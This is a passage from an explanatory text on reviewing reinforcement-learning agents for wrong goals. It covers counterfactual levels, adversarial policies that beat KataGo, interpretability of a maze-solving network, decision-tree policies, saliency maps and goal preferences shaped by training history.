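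Huber and colleagues also tested their generated pictures on Space Invaders, with a normal agent and one that couldn't see the player's own laser cannon. The pictures led the normal agent to choose the intended action 70% of the time and the flawed agent 53%. In the examples they show, the generator altered the cannon for the normal agent but not for the flawed one. A reviewer could therefore learn from such pictures what an agent ignores.

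This would probably not have worked for the CoinRun agent. The coin always appeared with the end wall in its training levels, so a generator trained on them might well redraw both together. Someone would first have to record the agent in levels with the coin elsewhere, and those recordings would show the problem without a generator.

Gajcin and Dusparic warn that unrealistic counterfactuals waste people's time and can erode their trust in the system. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, point out that editing single states can create situations that no sequence of actions would produce, and can miss plans that take several steps. They avoid this by branching off from a state that the agent visited. One of their algorithms takes up to three actions that differ from the original ones and then lets the policy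 continue.

Their method explains a reward function learned from data, rather than a policy. For example, a viewer who sees that a car earned 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving can guess that the function penalizes swerving. They tested the explanations on a neural network that stood in for a human viewer. The network got better at predicting the rewards of new trajectories but still made errors.

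Branching produces only possible states because every branch follows the environment's rules and layout. For the same reason, it can't move the coin, and neither can Frost and colleagues' exploratory policy.

### Training an opponent to find failures

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of an agent's environment, and a program can learn to be the opponent that causes the agent the most trouble. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained an adversary program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, but it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when choosing them.

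KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into positions with large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo badly misjudges. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the group. Because the estimates stayed high while KataGo could still have saved the game, a summary that relied on them could easily have missed the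 mistake.

Ordinary games had not revealed the weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analyzed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. People trying to play good Go presumably seldom create such positions. A reviewer who watched 300 ordinary games without seeing this blunder could put its rate below 1% against ordinary opponents, but KataGo lost 97% of its games against the adversary. For the bound to cover the adversary's games too, W (the factor by which an episode can be more likely in use than in testing) would have to be at least 97.

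The adversary's strategy was more general than a memorized sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

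Wang and colleagues' first search had found a different flaw. It produced an adversary that tricked KataGo, playing without tree search, into ending the game too early, and won 99.9% of its games. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They found the more serious weakness only by searching again. A search tends to find the failure that is easiest to reach, so a summary that shows one failure may miss others.

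### Searching again after repairs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions like those the adversary exploited. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

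*Beyond the Board*, by the research institute FAR.AI, reports a similar result for KataGo's December 2023 network. A new adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also tested the May 2024 network, and another adversary won 56% of its games against it at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two defenses of their own. First, they ran nine rounds of training, and in each round they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries at normal levels of search, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Second, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old kind caused the weakness. An adversary beat this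 program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The repairs made attacks harder and increased the computation they required, but Tseng and colleagues also found that defending a program against any one fixed attack takes little computation. If a supplier shows a customer clips of a repaired agent handling the situations that used to defeat it, the clips show only that the supplier fixed those situations. KataGo's training on the old ring-shaped positions didn't reliably carry over to the new ones, even though the differences were subtle to a human player, so the customer should ask for a new search for attacks that defeat the repaired agent.

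### Building levels for a CoinRun-like agent

A reviewer who suspects that an agent has learned the wrong goal doesn't need an adversary if she can say what that goal might be. Suppose the summary of a CoinRun-like agent shows it collecting coins at the right end of every level. With help from someone who can edit the game, she could proceed as follows.

First she lists the goals that fit the clips, including obvious ones such as getting the coin, reaching the end wall and continuing to the right. To find others, she can ask the designer what never varied in training. Here that would include the positions of the coin and the wall, and the side on which the agent starts.

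Then she needs levels where these goals lead to different behavior. Following Witty and colleagues, she should change as little as possible in each kind of level.

| Level | Get the coin | Reach the end wall | Keep going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: coin next to the end wall | collects the coin | collects the coin | collects the coin |
| Coin on a low ledge halfway | collects the coin | runs past it | runs past it |
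| Agent starts on the far side of the wall, with the coin between it and the wall | turns left | turns left | goes right |

The ordinary levels check that the agent can finish a level. The ledge levels distinguish the first goal from the other two, and the levels that start beyond the wall distinguish the third from the first two. Like Langosco and colleagues, she also allows for accidental contact with the coin, by rerunning the ledge levels with the coin hidden from the agent but still present in the game.

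She has the program generate 100 levels of each kind, with different enemies and obstacles every time. Before she runs anything, she writes down what counts as collecting the coin, passing it and failing. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Levels | Collected the coin | Passed it or went the other way | Died or got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Coin on a ledge | 14 | 79 | 7 |
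| Same levels, coin erased from view | 11 | 82 | 7 |
| Start beyond the wall | 2 | 91 | 7 |

The agent died or got stuck about equally often in all four sets, so it hadn't lost its skill. It touched the coin on the ledge 14 times when it could see the coin and 11 times when it couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Beyond the wall, it nearly always ran away from both the coin and the wall. Of the three goals on her list, only "keep going right" fits these results.

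Examples from outside the training distribution don't rule out other goals that would fit the agent's behavior. A reader who sees the agent pass coins that have been moved away from the wall can't tell whether it doesn't pursue coins at all or only recognizes a coin with a wall behind it. If the agent had collected nearly every coin instead, the reader could have replaced the coin with another yellow object, because one of the maze agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments had learned to pursue a color.

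Her new summary should show these counts alongside the clips. Five random clips from the ledge levels have a 53% chance of including at least one in which the agent collects the coin. Shown alone, that clip would suggest that the agent is pursuing the coin, while a clip of the agent running past would suggest that it isn't. If the summary shows one clip of each outcome, labeled "14 of 100" and "79 of 100", viewers are less likely to give either one too much weight. The clips for each outcome should be drawn at random, because choosing them by importance would bring back the bias in the agent's own estimates.

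A program that can calculate the best possible score in every level can do part of this work by collecting clips from levels with high regret, the measure that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in training.

### What the new examples can miss

All these methods depend on someone's guess about what will vary in use, even if the guess is only implicit in the design of a level generator. Testing 20 features one at a time, with one alteration each, takes 20 sets of levels, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when fog and roadworks appear together. Testing every combination would take more than a million sets (2²⁰). Records from the place where the agent will work are probably the best source of features and combinations to try, but a new kind of job may have no such records.

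A search that fails to find a problem is also only weak evidence of safety. In three of the nine rounds of Tseng and colleagues' experiments, the new adversary did relatively poorly against the KataGo version it had trained to beat. Those three versions looked more robust than the others, but the adversary from the ninth round could beat all of them, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Against the final version, a separately trained adversary won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits. That result would have looked reassuring if the ninth adversary had not won 42% at 65,536 visits.

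The reviewer can roughly estimate d, the probability that the search would reveal a flaw, by trying the search on agents with known flaws. If it exposes the flaw in eight out of ten such agents, d is around 0.8. By the Bayes formula for clean summaries, finding nothing would then lower her estimated probability of a flaw from 50% to 17%. This is probably too optimistic, because planted or known flaws are likely to be easier to find than unknown ones.

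Altered levels can also make an agent look worse than it is. The invented agent missed the coin in 86% of the ledge levels, but its failure rate in use depends on how common such levels are. If 5% of the levels in use have the coin on a ledge and the rest are ordinary, it will fail in about 10% of levels overall (0.05 × 86% + 0.95 × 6%), compared with 6% if all were ordinary. If every level has the coin on a ledge, it will fail in 86%. A summary should therefore include the expected frequency of each kind of level, or a note that it is unknown.

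Viewers may not discount failures that come from rare or artificial situations. The nearest evidence is the pilot study for "Trust me on this", where a collision clip seems to have outweighed the others. Such failures probably make people underrate a good agent, though the study didn't test this. Someone who had seen only KataGo's games against the adversary would think it was a weak program, because it loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat. That impression would mislead a player who wants help analyzing her own games, but it would be a useful warning to anyone who plans to let strangers play against KataGo for money.

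## Adding evidence from the network and its training history

Whoever designs an altered level has to guess what will change when the agent is in use. A reviewer can make better guesses by studying the agent's network and the record of its training. In a few experiments, researchers have used such evidence to predict what agents would do outside their training distribution. But the evidence can also mislead, so she should ask, as she would about a set of clips, which inputs someone checked and whether the check would have exposed a flaw.

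### A mouse with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During its training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the top right corner.

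Before looking inside the network, Mini and colleagues checked whether the layout of a maze could predict the mouse's choice. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner parted at some point, the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. It tended to do so when three distances were short:

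- the straight line from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese.

A formula that combined these distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of the mazes not used to fit it. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. The third distance is odd, because a mouse looking for the quickest way to the cheese should care about steps, not straight lines through walls. Mini and colleagues think cheese attracts the mouse more when it is close on the screen, though they are less sure of this than of the effect of steps.

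A reviewer who lists "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" as candidate goals would therefore find that neither fits. She needs a conditional goal, such as "go to the cheese if it is near, otherwise to the corner", and even the formula is wrong in about one maze in six. She could learn this without looking inside the network, since the prediction uses only the maze layouts and the mouse's behavior, but she would have to run the mouse in mazes where the cheese had moved.

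### Finding and editing the cheese signal

Mini and colleagues then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese, even when the cheese was outside the training region.

To test whether these channels affect the mouse's choices, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze and checked the mouse's most likely move at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would be close to zero if the channels carried only the position of the cheese, so the channels probably carry other information too.

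The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting one activation in one channel to a high value, as if there were cheese at that point. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

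In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference from its activations while the mouse ran. The mouse then often acted as if the cheese were invisible, but in a few mazes it behaved differently from a mouse that couldn't see any cheese. Adding the difference instead did not change how strongly the mouse pursued the cheese.

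Such a study benefits a reviewer mainly because it can help distinguish a wrong goal from a failure of perception. For example, the corridor agent that walks away from a coin may detect only coins to its right. If its network clearly registers coins on the left, that explanation becomes less likely but isn't ruled out, because later parts of the network might not use the signal.

But Mini and colleagues already knew from earlier tests that the mouse sometimes ignored the cheese. They looked for the mechanism afterwards and did not predict the mixed behavior from the mouse's activations. They studied the activations of only one network, in one kind of maze. The results on distances are broader, because similar patterns appeared in a dozen other mice trained with smaller or larger cheese regions.

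### Policies that a person can read

If the policy were a short list of rules, a reviewer would not have to search a network for them. A decision tree is such a policy. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the situation, such as whether the car's speed is below zero, and the results determine the action.

Researchers often make these trees by training a neural network and then building a tree to imitate it, but the imitation can be poor. On Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, a neural network scored −191 and a tree that imitated it scored −854 (higher is better). A reviewer would learn little about the network from reading that tree.

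*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains the tree itself. It uses PPO, the same algorithm as the CoinRun agents, but a tree replaces the network that chooses the actions. A second network still estimates future rewards during training. The reviewer can therefore read the policy that chooses the agent's actions. After the researchers removed redundant branches, the trees had about 50 nodes on average, counting questions and actions.

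One test of SYMPOL used DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent has to get past lava to a goal square. The lava and the goal, which is in the top right corner, never move. The agent solved the task consistently, so clips of it would have looked fine. But it had not learned to look for the goal. Its tree contained only two rules, which were to keep an empty square on the left (in effect, to follow the wall) and not to step into lava.

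To confirm this, Marton and colleagues put the goal and the lava in random places, and the agent got stuck. A new tree trained with random placements included rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it, and it solved the altered levels. Neural networks trained on the original level also got stuck, but nobody could have read the reason from their weights. Delfosse and colleagues similarly found the flaw in their Pong agents by reading that a decision depended on the opponent's paddle.

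A record of behavior can't determine what an agent does in untested states. Readable policies largely avoid this problem. When the policy is a decision tree, a reader can follow its branches for any situation she can describe, including one that no agent has ever encountered. She still has to work out which situations will occur and where the actions will lead. For example, following the wall works in one grid and fails in another, and she can't tell which from the tree unless she also knows the grid.

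The DistShift example may make this look easier than it is. DistShift's designers built the level to test whether agents generalize wrongly, so Marton and colleagues had reason to expect a problem. They didn't test whether readers without that knowledge would find the problem, or how well people can read larger trees.

Trees also work well only on some tasks. The table shows average scores, with higher being better.

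| Task | SYMPOL tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCar: drive a weak car up a hill | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −191 |
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft | −57 | 241 |
| LavaGap: get through a gap in the lava | 0.953 | 0.760 |

The tree matched the network on the first two tasks and beat it on the last, but it did far worse at landing the spacecraft. Marton and colleagues expect trees to work better in environments made of distinct categories, such as wall, lava and goal, than in those governed by physics.

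The inputs in these tasks were named quantities or types of object. A CoinRun agent works from pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean little to a reader. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) lists reinforcement learning, images and text among the areas where tree-based models face significant limits. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a readable policy for a simple controller, but probably not for a car that drives by camera.

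### Saliency maps

Saliency maps can be made for most agents that work from images. One common method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this for every patch. The patches that change the output most when blurred appear as bright areas on the map.

A bright area in a saliency map does not by itself show that the agent understands what is there. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had used these maps and found 46 claims about agents' behavior in 11 papers. All of them treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behavior. Only three of the claims came with any further experiment.

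To test such explanations, Atrey and colleagues trained agents on two Atari games and changed the games themselves instead of blurring the picture. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball hits the bricks from behind. The maps were bright around the tunnel, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel was just as useful, but the bright area faded or grew stronger depending on the tunnel's position. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. Because the brightness depended on location, it was not good evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

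In Amidar, the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. This suggested that the agent used the score to find its way around the board. Atrey and colleagues tampered with the score in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every few steps;
- replacing it with random numbers;
- freezing it;
- making it count down from 3,000.

The agent earned less, mostly because it died early, and how much less depended on the change. Yet the brightness of the score in the maps over time stayed almost the same as in normal games. Someone with only the maps could not have predicted which change would reduce the agent's earnings most.

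A third example shows how easily viewers see patterns that aren't there. Atrey and colleagues had the impression that Amidar's enemies were brighter when they were close to the player, as one would expect of an agent that watches out for them. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer or farther away barely changed their brightness.

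The Amidar maps were still useful because they suggested altering the displayed score. The score has no effect on the game, so a reviewer choosing alterations by hand would probably have left it alone, but the agent depended on it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to find hypotheses, then testing each one by changing the game. They suggest stating what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behavior should follow. For a self-driving car, the hypothesis might be that pedestrians are bright on the map, so the car has learned to recognize them and will brake for them. The tester can then put pedestrians in new places and count how often the car brakes.

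### Predicting preferences from the training history

The clips in a summary usually come from the last environment the agent trained in. Suppose one agent trained only to collect red crosses, while another trained first to collect blue diamonds and then to collect red crosses. Clips of the two agents collecting red crosses would probably look alike, but in mazes with other objects the second agent is more likely to go for anything blue or diamond-shaped.

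Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such effects with agents that moved through random 8×8 mazes and received an image of the maze as input. In each training stage, the maze contained an object worth 1 point, and the agent lost 0.1 points for every step that didn't reach it. Each object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring.

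They trained 12 agents in one stage, one for each combination of color and shape. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a different red or black object. This added 96 agents trained in two stages, for a total of 108. They left blue objects out of the second stage because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways, so results for the two colors should mirror each other.

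The researchers tested each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added the color green and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 games per pair, or 27,600 in all.

Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so it might have chosen erratically. Brown and Young tested this by giving every object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

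P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of those pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, most of which had trained with a worthless second object in the maze.

The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences outside their training distribution. After testing an agent on some pairs of objects, a reviewer can use this consistency to help predict its choices on other pairs. It doesn't help her infer the agent's preferences from training clips, because the scores came from its choices in the test mazes.

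Several patterns linked preferences to training:

- Shape usually mattered more than color. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and cared little about diamonds.
- Early goals persisted. Agents trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue and for diamonds.
- If the two goals had a feature in common, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.
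- When the goals had a feature in common, reversing the order of training could change the preferences considerably.

### A small model of what training does

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals, without looking at its network. It describes each object by ten features (four colors and six shapes) and gives it the value

v = φ · S w

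where φ lists the object's features. The vector w contains ten numbers that change during training. S is a table, the same for all agents, which determines how quickly the agents learn to value each feature and how training on one feature affects the others. If an object is alone in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).

A program simulates a training stage by adjusting w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the goal. A bonus for randomness, with weight τ, keeps the value of the goal from rising above 1/τ. The second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced, so effects of early training can persist. The whole model has 57 fitted numbers, compared with 4.8 million parameters in each agent's network.

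Training on one object also raises the value of similar objects. In the model, the gain for another object φ′, as a share of the gain for the goal φ, is

(φ′ · S Sᵀ φ) / (φ · S Sᵀ φ)

The table shows this share for four cases, calculated from the values of S Sᵀ that Brown and Young publish.

| Training goal | Blue object with the same shape | Red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63% | 25% |
| Red diamond | 42% | 47% |

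In the model, as in the experiments, an agent trained on red crosses learns mostly about crosses, while one trained on red diamonds learns slightly more about red. The model also explains why a new feature gains less if the goals overlap. If all values start at zero, training on red diamonds gives red crosses 42% of their final value. The second stage of training can then add only the remaining 58%, and some of that goes to the color red.

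Brown and Young tested whether the model could predict the choices of agents they had not used to fit it. The table gives the prediction error as KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Agents used to fit the model | Agents used to test it | Model's error | Error if all outcomes were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of all agents | The remaining quarter | 0.153 | 0.368 |
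| One training stage | Two training stages | 0.185 | 0.378 |
| No second object in training | A second object in training | 0.154 | 0.366 |

The second row is the most impressive, because the model predicted the effects of a kind of training it had never been fitted to. Fitting a separate score for every object directly to each agent's own choices still gave a lower error, 0.092, which is the best any model of this type could do.

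When Brown and Young included only the last training stage in their model, its error rose from 0.153 to 0.207, but when they included both stages and ignored their order, the error hardly changed. A supplier should therefore give reviewers a list of all the goals on which an agent has trained, not just the latest. With that list, a reviewer of the agent that collects red crosses would add "go to blue things" and "go to diamonds" to her candidate goals. She could then test the agent in mazes that contain a red cross and a blue diamond.

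However, she couldn't use the model's numbers for a different agent. Brown and Young had to fit them to the choices of many similar agents in about 82,000 combinations of agent and object pair, all outside the training distribution. They used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. They also assume that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. They hope to extend the method to systems such as language models, which go through several stages of training, but haven't tested it on any.

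### Whether looking inside only moves the problem

An account of a network's internals may have its own coverage problem. Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by looking at activations in particular mazes, and those activations depend on the maze just as the mouse's moves do. Another circuit might take over in a kind of maze they didn't try. Their edits to the channels also steered the mouse less well than real cheese did, which strengthens this concern.

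Given this objection, such an account isn't proof, but it can still add to the evidence from clips. The network's weights are the same in every state, so it is reasonable to guess that a mechanism that operates in many different mazes will also operate in the next one. An analyst can also examine what the network represents in a state where the agent's action looks normal. This might show, for example, that the network has no signal for pedestrians even though the agent behaves well in every clip.

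The benefit of analyzing the network depends on whether the analysis can catch flaws that the clips miss. If a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a serious flaw, and the clips would show such a flaw one time in ten, seeing no flaw in them lowers her estimate only to 47%. If an analyst also studies the network, with a 50% chance of finding the flaw whether or not the clips show it, and finds nothing, her estimate drops to 31%. If the analyst looked only at activations from training levels, he would probably miss the same flaws as the clips, and her estimate should stay close to 47%.

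The designer can check the analyst's account of the network by asking him to predict the agent's behavior in levels he hasn't used. For the CoinRun-like agent, he might claim that the network responds to a coin only when a wall is behind it. Before anyone runs the agent, he should write down how often it will collect a coin in the middle of a level, with and without a wall behind the coin. If adding the wall doesn't make the agent collect the coin more often, the claim is probably wrong, even if pictures of the activations seem to support it.
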